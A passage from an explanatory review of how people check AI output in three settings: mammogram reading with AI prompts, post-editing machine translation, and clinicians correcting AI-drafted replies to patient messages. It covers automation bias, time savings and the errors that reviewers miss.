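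The researchers deliberately chose many cases that the software got wrong. It had marked 26 cancers correctly and missed 14. Of the 20 women without cancer, it had put false marks on the mammograms of 14 and none on those of the other six.

On the 14 cancers that the software missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided (about ten cancers) to 39% with the software (about five or six). An experienced reader could therefore see most of these cancers without the software.

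Readers handled the false prompts better. Among the 14 healthy women whose mammograms had false marks, readers recalled fewer with the software than without it, and specificity rose from 21% to 39%. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report in the radiology trade publication AuntMinnie, describes one such case, in which the software put three marks on a normal mammogram, two with a score of 35 and one with a score of 10. Six of the ten readers wanted to recall the woman when reading unaided, but only two did with the software. The low scores may have reassured them, so a prompt can discourage recall as well as encourage it.

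The eye-tracking effects are in the same direction but much smaller. On cancers the software missed, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses on one spot) per second with the software and 0.47 without it, or about one fewer over a 30-second reading. On cases with false prompts, their fixations were slightly shorter, at 0.54 seconds compared with 0.56. Hall (2026) reports in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that gaze didn't change on cases where the software was right. Taib and colleagues conclude that readers searched less when the software had failed to mark the right place. But one lost fixation seems too little to explain a fall of 32 percentage points, and these averages can't show whether readers never looked at the cancer or looked at it and dismissed it.

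Median reading time also rose, from 25 seconds when the software displayed no prompts to 34 seconds when it displayed four or more. Images with many prompts may be harder to read anyway, so the prompts may not account for the whole increase. The paper advises software companies to reduce missed cancers without increasing the number of prompts. That requires a more accurate program, because lowering any given program's threshold for marking a region catches more cancers but also adds false marks.

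### What the small test can establish

Two thirds of the women in Taib and colleagues' set had cancer, compared with fewer than one in a hundred in ordinary screening. The software was wrong on 28 of the 60 cases, far more often than it would be in practice. Readers who expect many cancers recall women more readily, and the rarity of cancer in real screening separately affects how they search. The 32-point fall is therefore a poor guide to how many cancers a screening programme would miss. It also comes from 14 cancers, one company's software and readers with little experience with AI.

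Another weakness is that everyone read unaided first and with the software second, so the comparison mixes the effects of the software and of reading the cases again. Practice or memory should have improved the second reading, which makes the fall in sensitivity more striking. But both main results also fit a simpler explanation, that the readers had become less willing to recall patients by the second round. That alone would lower sensitivity on the missed cancers and raise specificity on the false prompts. The readers' unchanged gaze on correctly marked cases is some evidence against this explanation. A control group that read the cases twice without the software, or a design in which half the readers used it first, would have shown whether the software caused the changes.

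### The same change in gaze with a better result

A year earlier, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2025) also tracked readers' eyes and found a more favourable outcome, in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*. Twelve breast radiologists from ten institutions read 150 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, with and without a program called Transpara.

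| | Unaided | With the software |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy (AUC) | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Sensitivity | 81.7% | 87.2% |
| Specificity | 89.0% | 91.1% |
| Reading time | 29.4 seconds | 30.8 seconds |
| Share of the breast covered by fixations | 11.1% | 9.5% |
| Time spent looking at the cancer | 4.4 seconds | 5.4 seconds |

AUC is the probability that a reader rates a randomly chosen mammogram with cancer as more suspicious than one without. Its rise was clearly larger than chance would produce. The differences in sensitivity, specificity and reading time could each be due to chance, though the difference in sensitivity came close to the usual threshold for statistical significance. The readers saved no time, but they looked longer at the cancers and covered about a seventh less of the breast.

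Gommers and colleagues call this a more efficient search, and it is whenever the software has marked the cancer, but a cancer it hasn't marked lies in the part of the breast that readers now cover less thoroughly. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* reports the team's own concern that AI recommendations could draw readers' eyes to the marked areas and encourage automation bias. The two eye-tracking studies may well describe the same behaviour and differ in their results because Taib and colleagues looked separately at the software's failures.

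AI support has also made readers faster and less sensitive. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, another study with an unusually high share of cancers, AI support cut the average time for two readers to assess an examination from 21 seconds to 13. Sensitivity fell by 7% and specificity rose by 28%. Timing ended when the reader decided whether to flag the examination, so it excludes any time spent describing the findings.

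### The MASAI trial

Reader studies use selected cases, and the radiologists know that their decisions won't affect a patient. The best evidence on real screening comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial whose final results appear in Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, with two radiologists per mammogram, or to screening with AI support.

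| | AI-supported screening | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per thousand women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per thousand women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The detection rates come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, and the counts of interval cancers come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings.

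Interval cancers were the trial's main outcome because they include the cancers that screening missed. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the plausible range is from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance that an increase of up to 20% would count as "no worse". The result meets that standard, but it doesn't establish that AI reduces interval cancers.

The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant, but it depends on how researchers calculate it. They divide the number of cancers found at screening by the sum of those cancers and the interval cancers. With about 53,000 women in each group, readers in the AI group found roughly 75 more cancers at screening, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers, so many of the extra cancers would not have come to light before the next screening round. Finding them sooner may help the women, or some might never have caused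 harm. The expert panel thinks a real benefit is more likely, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive (able to spread) and had not reached the lymph nodes.

### One reader or two

The 44% saving came from using fewer readers, not from reading faster. Transpara gave each examination in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious places for the radiologists.

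Standard screening needs two readings per woman. A 44% cut leaves about 1.12, so a person still read every mammogram, but only roughly one woman in eight had two readers. Women in the AI group were assigned no more readers than women in the standard group, so the extra detections must have come from the AI's marks and scores, or from radiologists taking more care with examinations they knew to be high-risk.

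This arrangement puts the second reader where cancers are most common, but it leaves one person alone with the cancers that the software scored low. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* gives figures that help to estimate how many of those a single reader would miss. Of 949 cancers that two readers had found at screening without AI, 880 had the top score of 10 and 69 scored lower. In 21 of those 69 cases, only one of the two readers had picked out the cancer. If one of the two had been chosen at random to read each of these 21 cases alone, about ten cancers would have been missed, or roughly 1% of the 949. The number could be higher if a low score, or the absence of marks, makes the single reader less thorough.

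Another option is to hide the software's results from the radiologists while they read. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram this way. If the AI's score was above a set level, the examination went to a joint discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. The AI's results can't make the radiologists complacent during these first readings, but both radiologists still have to read every mammogram.

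Risk scores also shift with the software and the clinic. An update to Transpara raised the share of screen-detected cancers given the top score from 87.1% to 93.5%, but the share of interval cancers given that score stayed at about 45%. In an NHS study of Google's system, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, the AI found more cancers in old mammograms than the first human reader had. When the researchers connected it to 12 working sites, its scores had shifted and they had to reset the threshold. In a programme that assigns readers by score, such a shift would unintentionally change who gets a second reader.

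### How average benefit and harm coexist

MASAI's results are averages over all women, while Taib and colleagues' 32-point fall applies only to cancers the software missed, so both can be true. Suppose the software lowers readers' sensitivity by 32 percentage points on cancers it leaves unmarked, as in the experiment, and raises it by 8 points (a made-up figure) on cancers it marks. The table shows the effect on 1,000 women with cancer.

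| Share of cancers marked | Extra cancers found, marked | Extra cancers missed, unmarked | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 52 | 112 | 60 fewer found |
| 80% | 64 | 64 | None |
| 90% | 72 | 32 | 40 more found |
| 95% | 76 | 16 | 60 more found |

The software must mark more than 80% of cancers for a net gain. In general:

break-even share = loss on unmarked cancers ÷ (loss on unmarked cancers + gain on marked cancers)

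Here the software must mark 32 ÷ (32 + 8), or 80%, of cancers to break even. If the loss in real screening were only 10 points, it would need to mark 56%. If it marks 90% of 1,000 cancers, the programme finds 40 more overall, but misses cancers in 32 women whose reader would have found them without the software. These are different women from the 72 who gain, and a trial that reports only averages can't show how many there are.

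The first row matches the mix of cancers in Taib and colleagues' experiment, where the software had marked 26 of 40. With that mix, average sensitivity would fall even with software that helps in ordinary screening. A week after their paper, the same journal published a study in which AI brought general radiologists' cancer detection closer to that of breast specialists. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* (2026), Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, attributes the difference between the two results to the human reader. Readers surely matter, but so does the share of cancers that the software had marked, and the results could differ even if the readers behaved identically.

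Real software may be close to the break-even share or comfortably above it, depending on which cancers are counted. In the Norwegian sample, 79.9% of all cancers had the top score, which would give almost no net change. The share was 92.7% among cancers found at screening, which would give a gain of about five points, but only 40.0% among interval cancers. These comparisons are rough because a top score for the whole examination doesn't mean the software marked the right place. The higher share is probably the better guide, because many interval cancers don't show on the screening mammogram, so readers couldn't have found them even without the software.

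Better software could mark a larger share of cancers and indicate when the absence of a mark is unreliable. Gommers, quoted in RSNA's *AI spots more lesions on mammograms*, says her team is developing ways to predict when the AI is uncertain, so that radiologists can use it only where it is likely to help. That would reduce the harm from missed cancers only if the software tends to be uncertain about the ones it misses, because a cancer it confidently scores as normal would still reach the radiologist without a mark.

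## Post-editing machine translation

Post-editing is translators' term for correcting a machine's draft. The translator sees the original text next to the draft and changes the draft until it is good enough to deliver. Translation researchers have compared editing with starting over more directly than anyone else. They have also looked for a threshold of draft quality below which the translator would finish sooner by ignoring the draft.

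### Time, keystrokes and thought

Post-editing is nearly as old as machine translation. Koponen (2016), in *Is machine translation post-editing worth the effort?*, traces it to a 1958 plan at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, to translate Russian scientific papers into English. The planners expected editors to know English grammar and the technical vocabulary, but not Russian. In 1966 a committee report found that post-editing wasn't worth the time and difficulty, which was one reason American funding ended.

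Later experiments have not supported the idea that editors can work without the source text. In one experiment Koponen describes, people corrected machine translations without seeing the source, and evaluators accepted only 26% to 35% of the edited sentences as correct. A sentence can read smoothly and still have the wrong meaning, so editors have to compare the translation with the source.

In 2001, the translation scholar Krings divided the effort of post-editing into three kinds. Temporal effort is the time the work takes, technical effort is the physical work of inserting, deleting and moving words, and cognitive effort is the thinking needed to notice errors and plan corrections. The time includes both the physical work and the thinking, so a translator can spend a long while on a sentence and type very little.

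Software can record time and keystrokes, but mental effort is harder to measure. Krings asked translators to talk through their decisions as they worked, which slowed them down and changed how they thought. Other researchers have used eye tracking or counted pauses between keystrokes, but have found it hard to link a pause to a particular problem.

Some corrections need far more thought than others. Koponen reports that sentences that are quick to edit tend to need different word endings or one noun swapped for another, while slow sentences need a new word order or contain mistranslated idioms. Very long and very short sentences both take longer than the number of edits would predict. Translators differ more in their time and keystrokes than in how many changes they make.

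### How to calculate an edit rate

The usual measure of technical effort is the edit rate, which is the edit distance divided by the length of the sentence:

edit rate = (insertions + deletions + substitutions + moves) ÷ number of words

To calculate translation edit rate (TER), a program finds the smallest number of changes needed to turn the machine's translation into the corrected version.

*DivEMT* (Sarti, Bisazza and colleagues, 2022) includes an example in which translators corrected machine translations of the English sentence "Inland waterways can be a good theme to base a holiday around." The Dutch machine translation ended with words meaning roughly "to put a holiday around". The translator replaced the verb "zetten" (put) with "organiseren" (organise), changing one word in 12, an edit rate of 8%. The Italian translator replaced "per fondare" with "su cui basare" (on which to base),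 which counts as two substitutions and one insertion in a corrected sentence of 14 words, or 21%. The Ukrainian translator rewrote nearly the whole sentence.

The edit rate is calculated from the finished sentence and doesn't measure how the translator got there. A translator who deletes the draft and retypes it with one word changed gets the same score as one who changes only that word. Neither the edit rate nor edit distance measures how serious a mistake was.

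Two other scores are common. BLEU scores a machine translation from 0 to 100 by how many short sequences of words it shares with a reference translation. The fuzzy match score compares sequences of three characters using the Dice coefficient, which radiotherapy researchers use to measure the overlap between two contours.

### The search for a threshold

In *Living on the edge* (2015), Parra Escartín and Arcedillo looked for the threshold at the Spanish translation company where they worked. Ten staff translators translated a software user guide of about 7,000 words into Spanish. For part of the text, the company's translation memory (a database of its past translations) offered the same or a similar sentence. The researchers randomly divided the rest into two halves, and the translators translated one from scratch and edited machine translations of the other. The machine translations came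 from a rule-based system, which applies hand-written grammar rules and dictionaries, and which the company had spent over three years adapting.

Eight translators produced 24% more words an hour on average when editing machine translation, but individual results ranged from 1% fewer to 56% more. The researchers excluded two other translators because one had switched on predictive typing and the other had corrected too little to meet the client's standard. Including the second would probably have made editing look faster than it was.

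Parra Escartín and Arcedillo then grouped the edited sentences, including those from the translation memory, by score to find the point where the gain disappeared.

| Score | Editing was faster than translating from scratch | Editing was slower |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Above 45 | Below 45 |
| Edit rate | Below 30% | Above 40%, with mixed results from 30% to 40% |
| Fuzzy match | Above 75 | Below 75 |

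These thresholds agreed with the company's earlier experience of translating from English into Spanish. But a translator can't use them to decide whether to keep a draft, because the researchers calculated each score from the translator's finished version, so it isn't known until the editing is done.

The comparison may also make editing poor drafts look worse than it was. Nobody translated the same sentence both ways, so the researchers compared each group of edited sentences with the translator's average speed when translating other sentences from scratch. A difficult sentence is likely to get a poor machine translation and need many edits, but it would probably have taken longer than average to translate from scratch too.

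In *Comparing Post-editing based on Four Editing Actions*, do Carmo (2020) suggests another threshold: a translator who changes more than 25% of a sentence is translating rather than editing. He based the figure on how translation companies set prices. They generally give no discount for sentences that match the translation memory by less than 75%, because they assume such matches save no time.

Do Carmo tried the rule with 50 translators, who edited technical documents from English into European Portuguese. The average edit rate was exactly 25%, but 34% of the sentences and phrases were above the threshold, as were 53% of those in a catalogue of office supplies. Five items needed changes to more than half their words on average, and three of them were no more than six words long. Do Carmo didn't compare editing with translation from scratch, so his 25% is a definition of editing, not a measured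 break-even point. It is slightly stricter than the 30% at which the gain became uncertain in the Spanish study.

Parra Escartín and Arcedillo also found that all but one of the translators got through sentences that needed no changes faster when they came from the translation memory than when they came from machine translation. Since the translators made no edits in either case, the difference was checking time. They probably trusted the memory more because colleagues and the client had already approved its contents. For partial matches, the software also showed how the new source sentence differed from the stored one, so translators knew where to look. The researchers suggested highlighting the lowest-confidence parts of a machine translation to guide editors in the same way.

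### Why the threshold became harder to find

Neural machine translation has since replaced rule-based and statistical systems in most translation companies. Its sentences are usually fluent even when they are wrong. Editors have less to change, but the remaining errors can be harder to notice, so the number of edits is a weaker guide to how long the editing takes.

In *Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance*, Zouhar, Tamchyna and colleagues (2021) tested 13 neural systems on English texts that included news, a lease, an audit document and technical documentation. Fifteen professionals produced the Czech versions. They worked from a machine draft for some documents, from scratch for others, and for some from a finished human translation that was not marked as different from the machine drafts. The table gives selected results.

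| Draft | BLEU | Seconds per word |
|---|---|---|
| Human translation | – | 3.2 |
| Fastest machine draft to edit | 36.4 | 4.1 |
| Google | 37.6 | 4.5 |
| Machine draft with the lowest BLEU score | 25.4 | 5.1 |
| None (translation from scratch) | – | 6.0 |
| Microsoft | 33.1 | 6.0 |
| System that translates whole documents | 37.4 | 8.0 |
| Slowest machine draft to edit | 35.7 | 8.3 |

Translators made fewer changes to the output of better systems, but they didn't reliably work faster. They edited the lowest-scoring system's output faster than that of several much better ones. Across all 13 systems, editing averaged about 5.8 seconds per word, compared with 6.0 for translating from scratch, and Zouhar and colleagues report no significant difference. Among the eight best systems, editing time fell by about half a second per word for each extra BLEU point, but this trend did not hold across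 all 13.

All of these BLEU scores are below the Spanish threshold of 45, but they can't be compared with it directly, so they don't show that editing would lose time. Zouhar and colleagues scored each draft against an independent human translation, while Parra Escartín and Arcedillo scored theirs against the translator's corrected version. A draft nearly always resembles its own corrected version more closely, so the second method tends to give higher scores.

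The design could also have hidden a real relationship. Only one person edited each system's version of each document, so a slow translator could make a good system look bad. The times also include interruptions, whose effect the researchers limited by capping the pause before the first edit at ten seconds per word. They say the choice of cap greatly affects the results.

Translators spent just over half as long on the human translation as they would have spent translating from scratch, even though it was already of professional quality. This helps estimate how long checking takes, although some of the time went on changes, which may have been matters of taste. If translators treated a flawless machine draft the same way, it could make them at most 1.9 times as fast.

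### Gains by language

DivEMT found much larger time savings. Eighteen professional translators, three for each of six languages, worked on the same short English documents. They translated from scratch, edited drafts from Google Translate, and edited drafts from mBART-50, a freely available system. Each translator used the three methods in a different order. The gains below are the median increase in words per minute compared with translation from scratch, so a gain of 100% halves the time.

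| Language | Words per minute from scratch | Gain with Google | Gain with mBART-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 13.6 | 119% | 61% |
| Italian | 8.8 | 96% | 95% |
| Arabic | 13.1 | 84% | 10% |
| Ukrainian | 8.0 | 71% | 14% |
| Turkish | 17.9 | 34% | 12% |
| Vietnamese | 10.2 | 32% | 23% |

Dutch and Italian, which are related to English and have fairly simple word endings, gained the most from mBART-50. Arabic, Turkish and Ukrainian, which have many more endings and word forms, gained the least. Each language had only three translators, so some of the differences between languages could be differences between the translators.

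The systems tested help explain why DivEMT and the Czech study seem to disagree. Most of the Czech systems were close in quality, while in DivEMT, Google's drafts were far better than mBART-50's by every automatic score. Sarti and colleagues conclude that moving from medium to high quality saves meaningful time in most languages, even if small improvements among good systems do not. A threshold is still possible, but it would depend on the language and the translator, and could not be identified from a single score.

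DivEMT also did not assess the finished translations. Translators accepted about a quarter of Google's Dutch and Italian sentences unchanged, and about 3% of its Ukrainian and Vietnamese ones. If some of those unchanged sentences contained errors, part of the time saved came from missing them.

### Perceived and measured speed

Translators' impressions of their own speed are not a reliable substitute for timing them. The best-known study comparing the two, *Perception vs Reality* (2014), covered 20 staff at Deutsche Welle and the Netherlands Institute for Sound and Vision, two media organisations, who translated and edited articles for their employers' public websites. They had experience of translation but no training in post-editing, and the machine translation came from an older statistical system. Five people rated each translation direction on a scale from 1 (editing was faster) to 5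 (translating from scratch was faster).

| Direction | Measured change in speed with editing | Average perceived speed |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch to English | 13.6% faster | 2.25 |
| English to German | 3.5% faster | 4.2 |
| English to Dutch | 7.9% slower | 4.75 |
| German to English | 19.2% slower | 4.0 |

The staff's answers show that editing felt slightly faster from Dutch to English, although the study's abstract says it felt slower in every language pair. Editing was actually slower in two of the three directions where it felt slower. The staff were wrong only about English to German, where the real difference was too small for most people to notice.

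The stronger finding is that, for Dutch to English, four of the five translators preferred to translate from scratch, even though editing was faster and most of those with an opinion thought so. Translators may have good reasons to dislike editing, such as more tiring work or a loss of style.

DivEMT gives clearer evidence that translators misjudge their speed. All 18 of its translators were faster when editing than when working from scratch, but four rated editing as slower. Translators who noticed more serious mistranslations tended to report smaller gains. Sarti and colleagues suggest that a few frustrating sentences affect translators' overall impression more than the many easy ones do. If so, translators who rely on that impression to decide when to start over will sometimes abandon drafts that were saving them time.

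### Highlighting suspected errors

Ten years after the Spanish researchers suggested highlighting doubtful words, *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea on 42 professional translators. Several members of the team had also worked on DivEMT. They used texts that a neural system had translated from English into Italian and Dutch. About half the material came from social media and half from the abstracts of biomedical papers.

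Twenty-four of the translators did the main editing task, 12 for each language. The researchers first timed them on a few practice documents and then spread the fast and slow ones evenly over four groups:

- The first group saw no highlights.
- The second saw highlights based on human judgement. Three other translators per language had already edited the texts, and the highlights marked words that at least two of them had changed.
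- The third saw highlights from XCOMET, a program trained on errors that people had marked in earlier translations.
- The fourth saw highlights where the translation system was uncertain. The researchers ran the system ten times with random parts of its network switched off and marked the words whose probability varied most.

No kind of highlighting made translators consistently faster. Differences between individuals were much larger than differences between groups. The paper's text reports that the Italian translators edited faster with highlights, but several figures in its statistical model suggest they took longer, so the direction of the effect is unclear.

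The type of text seemed to matter more. At the end, everyone edited a few more documents without highlights, so the researchers could compare each person's speed with and without them. On social media posts, two thirds of the translators who had used highlights were faster with them, some three times as fast. On biomedical texts, two thirds were slower, and some took twice as long. Sarti and colleagues suggest that translators stop to check terminology when a medical term is highlighted, while highlights in social media posts usually mark matters of style that take seconds to fix.

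This explanation is plausible, but the comparison behind it is weak. The final round had only two biomedical documents, totaling 257 words, and the translators had edited different documents with highlights. If the final two were easier, the highlights would appear to have slowed people down even if they had not.

Highlights also led Italian translators to edit more and Dutch translators to edit less. The Italian group changed about 5% of the text without highlights and 12% to 16% with them, while the Dutch group changed 14% without them and 9% to 11% with them. The Dutch translators seem to have concentrated on the marked words and edited less elsewhere, while the Italian translators seem to have treated the marks as a reason to edit.

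### Errors that remained

QE4PE measured quality in two ways. Other professionals marked the errors in 148 of the finished passages. The researchers had also planted 13 serious errors in the unedited drafts, including reversed statements, swapped numbers and corrupted abbreviations. The error counts below are averages over the three translators in each group.

| Draft or highlighting | Major errors left, Italian | Major errors left, Dutch | Planted errors highlighted | Planted errors corrected |
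|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited draft | 55 | 39 | – | – |
| No highlights | 19 | 24 | – | 44% |
| Human judgement | 6 | 32 | 65% | 63% |
| XCOMET | 28 | 30 | 62% | 60% |
| System's uncertainty | 42 | 18 | 100% | 60% |

Professional translators without highlights missed more than half of the planted errors. Those with highlights caught 16 to 20 percentage points more, the study's best evidence that highlights help. But most of the translators said afterwards that the highlights had not helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed, and several found them distracting or too unreliable to use.

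Marking errors may not explain the whole improvement. The uncertainty method highlighted every planted error in both languages, but translators who used it corrected no more of them than the two groups whose highlights covered less than two thirds. Neither the human highlights nor XCOMET marked one planted error, a wrong abbreviation, but 58% of the translators with human highlights and 25% of those with XCOMET highlights corrected it, compared with none of those without highlights. The highlights may have made people read more carefully in general, or the groups may have differed by chance, since each had only six members.

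The counts of major errors give no reason to think that automatic highlights reduce ordinary errors. Across both languages, translators left 43 major errors without highlights, 38 with the human highlights, 58 with XCOMET's and 60 with the uncertainty method's. The Italian translators who saw automatic highlights edited more than those who saw none, yet left more major errors. One careless translator in a group of three could account for much of this difference.

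In one medical abstract, a study had found no significant differences in patients' main diagnoses. Researchers deliberately removed the "no" from the translation, and only 10 of the 24 translators restored it. All 12 who worked with automatic highlights saw a mark in that sentence, and five of them corrected it, compared with three of the six who had no highlights. A program can highlight only the words around a missing word, and here those words read well. A translator who checked the marked phrase without returning to the English would have found nothing wrong.

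The experiment may overstate how often such errors reach a reader. The translators were not medical specialists, their editing tool had no glossary or spellchecker, and translation companies often have a second person revise the work. The Czech study included this revision step. Seventeen professionals revised the first group's translations, as well as machine drafts that nobody had edited, and scored each error from 0 (neutral) to 3 (critical). Total severity averaged 0.51 per sentence for machine drafts the first group had edited, 0.61 for translations they had made from scratch, and 0.83 for the unedited drafts. Starting from a machine draft therefore didn't lower the quality of the first group's work.

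The legal text in that study, a lease, came out best, averaging 0.26 per sentence after the first round, compared with 0.74 for the news articles. Leases repeat standard phrases, which may make them easier to translate and check. But this was a single lease of 29 passages, and the average doesn't show whether the remaining errors affected what the tenant owed.

### Editing with large language models

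All of these experiments used systems built only to translate. Many translators now use general-purpose language models instead. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) interviewed six professional translators for *CHORUS*, and all six named chatbots as their main AI tool for everyday work. A chatbot asked to improve one aspect of a sentence often rewrites all of it. One translator said he could not tell whether it had fixed the terminology or only changed the style, so he went back and rechecked. Each repair request can therefore add checking time, because it produces a new draft.

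Wang and colleagues built a system in which seven AI agents each suggest edits to one aspect of a translation, such as accuracy, terminology or tone. The screen shows how each suggestion differs from the current draft. The system also records the translator's corrections and uses them to adjust later suggestions. Thirty licensed English–Chinese translators worked both with this system and with an ordinary chat interface to GPT-5.3. They finished 33.8% sooner with the new system and reported less mental effort.

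The result suggests that how an AI presents its changes can matter a good deal to the person checking them. It doesn't show that editing is better than translating from scratch, because both methods compared relied on AI.

Wang and colleagues also report better final translations, but they measured quality with two automatic scores, BLEU and COMET. In QE4PE, professional annotators judged that translators had substantially improved the biomedical texts, but XCOMET, a metric related to COMET, showed no improvement. A score that misses corrections of that size is unlikely to show whether a translator has left a serious error in a medical text.

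## Correcting AI-drafted replies to patients

Many hospitals let patients write to their doctors through an online portal, and some now use AI to draft the replies. A clinician may have to check a draft against the patient's message, the medical record and current medical advice, whereas a translator can check one against a single source text. In live use, the drafts have saved clinicians little or no time, although many clinicians find the work less tiring.

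### How a draft reaches the inbox

*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a large Dutch hospital drafts replies using software from Epic, an American supplier of electronic health records. An AI model first classifies each patient's message as general, results, medications or paperwork. The system then sends the instructions for that category to a second model, GPT-4, with the message and selected facts from the patient's record, such as age, allergies, medication and future appointments. The clinician sees the message and the draft together and chooses to start from the draft or from an empty reply. Nobody can send a draft to the patient without reviewing it.

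A clinician can tell from a quick read whether a draft is clear and polite, but checking whether it is right means rereading the patient's message, looking up anything in the record that the model didn't receive, and judging the medical advice. In one Dutch example, a patient recovering from norovirus asked about a stool test, and the draft advised waiting until three weeks after the symptoms. The clinician told the patient to wait four weeks and explained what would happen if the result was high.

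The clinician also has to think about what the draft should have asked. A Dartmouth press release, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, describes a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux who wrote about constant nausea. The AI draft suggested that she might need to adjust her diet because of the medication. A doctor replaced this with a question about whether she could be pregnant.

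An accurate reply can still be inappropriate for the person who reads it. Parents often write on behalf of teenagers. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which drafts twice revealed confidential information nobody had asked for.

The replies are short, so this checking has to be quick for the draft to save time. *Applications of Large Language Models in Radiation Oncology* (2026) reports that writing a reply from scratch takes an average of 3.6 minutes for clinicians in that specialty and 6.4 minutes for nurses. A minute spent searching the record could use up most of the saving.

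### Errors that doctors sent

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested whether doctors catch mistakes in AI-drafted replies to patients. Twenty primary care physicians from the Baltimore and Washington area reviewed 18 drafts, four of them with serious errors, in a simulated inbox. A summary by epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that 13 to 15 of the doctors failed to deal with each error. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the errors.

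| Error in the draft | How a doctor could notice it | Doctors who missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelt name of a medication | By reading the draft closely | 13 to 15 |
| Outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination | By knowing or looking up the current advice | 13 to 15 |
| No recognition of urgent signs of a possible blood clot | From the patient's symptoms | 13 to 15 |
| A child's diabetic ketoacidosis treated as a stomach bug | From the child's symptoms | 15 |

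Diabetic ketoacidosis is a life-threatening complication in which a lack of insulin makes the blood acidic. The draft gave general advice about stomach viruses, which would be reasonable for most vomiting children. Only five doctors noticed that the advice didn't fit this child.

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, doctors missed an average of two thirds of the four faulty drafts, and only one doctor fixed all four. Seven to nine doctors sent each faulty draft unedited, so at least four more must have edited it and left the error in. Edits therefore don't show that a doctor has checked the medical content.

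In a survey after the task, 95% of the same doctors called the drafts helpful, 90% trusted them, 80% said they reduced mental workload and 75% considered them safe to use.

Every doctor in the simulation worked from drafts, so the results can't show how many would have missed the ketoacidosis when writing their own replies. Automation bias is one possible explanation, as with the radiologists who followed wrong suggestions on mammograms, but doctors also misread symptoms without AI. The doctors may also have been less careful than usual because the patients weren't real. But more than a fifth of the drafts were faulty, and Biro and colleagues suggest that the many good drafts lowered the doctors' vigilance. This effect could be stronger in a clinic with fewer bad drafts.

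Hu and colleagues report that, in a simulation of messages from cancer patients, about 7% of the AI drafts could have caused severe harm or death if a clinician had sent them unedited. The study used invented messages and an early version of GPT-4, so the rate may be quite different with current systems.

### What the Dartmouth study measured

In 2026, press accounts of a Dartmouth study gave the impression that correcting AI drafts takes longer than writing replies. Shryock wrote in *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* that AI drafts often create more editing work than they save. Dartmouth said in its release that doctors may spend more time editing replies than they would writing them.

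In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) compared AI drafts with replies that clinicians had written independently, and inferred from the text how much editing the drafts would need. No clinician in the study edited a draft, and no one was timed. The study's press release lists the time doctors spend on editing as a subject for future work.

The researchers tested the drafts on only 700 messages, in three sets, and 100 of those messages were partly synthetic. They had collected 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their clinicians at a rural health system, but used 144,000 of them to train models.

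To estimate the editing, a specially trained AI model takes each sentence of the clinician's reply and looks for the same content in the draft. If it finds none, the clinician would have had to add that sentence. Whatever remains unmatched in the draft is material the clinician would have had to delete. The researchers combine two shares into one score:

match score = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

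When its instructions described the kinds of content clinicians use, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best commercial model, wrote drafts that contained 43% of the content in the clinicians' replies (recall). Clinicians would keep 20% of the content in those drafts (precision). The paper gives the model an overall score of 26% and treats this as a 26% reduction in editing.

That interpretation is based on two assumptions, that deleting a sentence takes as much effort as writing one and that clinicians would turn every draft into exactly the reply they would have written themselves. The researchers' comparison between clinicians casts doubt on the second. Three clinicians answered the same 40 messages, and when one clinician's reply was treated as the "draft" for another's, the score was only 24%. By this measure, the best AI drafts were about as close to a clinician's reply as a colleague's would be.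 Few doctors would rewrite three quarters of a sensible reply from a colleague, so the score probably exaggerates how much they would edit. It also leaves out the time they would spend checking the draft, including the sentences they keep.

### What clinicians add and remove

The study is more informative about the content of the drafts. The researchers worked with 13 doctors and nurses to define eight themes, then used a classifier to estimate how often each appeared. The table shows five of the themes, and its AI figures are averages for three small models that a hospital can run on its own computers.

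| Content | Clinicians' replies | Drafts without adaptation | Drafts after special training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 85% | 94% | 99% |
| Questions about symptoms | 36% | 2% | 29% |
| Questions about medication | 30% | 5% | 20% |
| Medical assessment | 34% | 89% | 28% |
| Treatment planning | 19% | 82% | 31% |

Drafts from the unadapted models usually contained an explanation of the problem and a proposed treatment, while clinicians more often asked for information first. A clinician working from such a draft would have to delete a premature diagnosis and add the missing questions. Adding the questions is harder because nothing in the draft reminds the clinician to do it.

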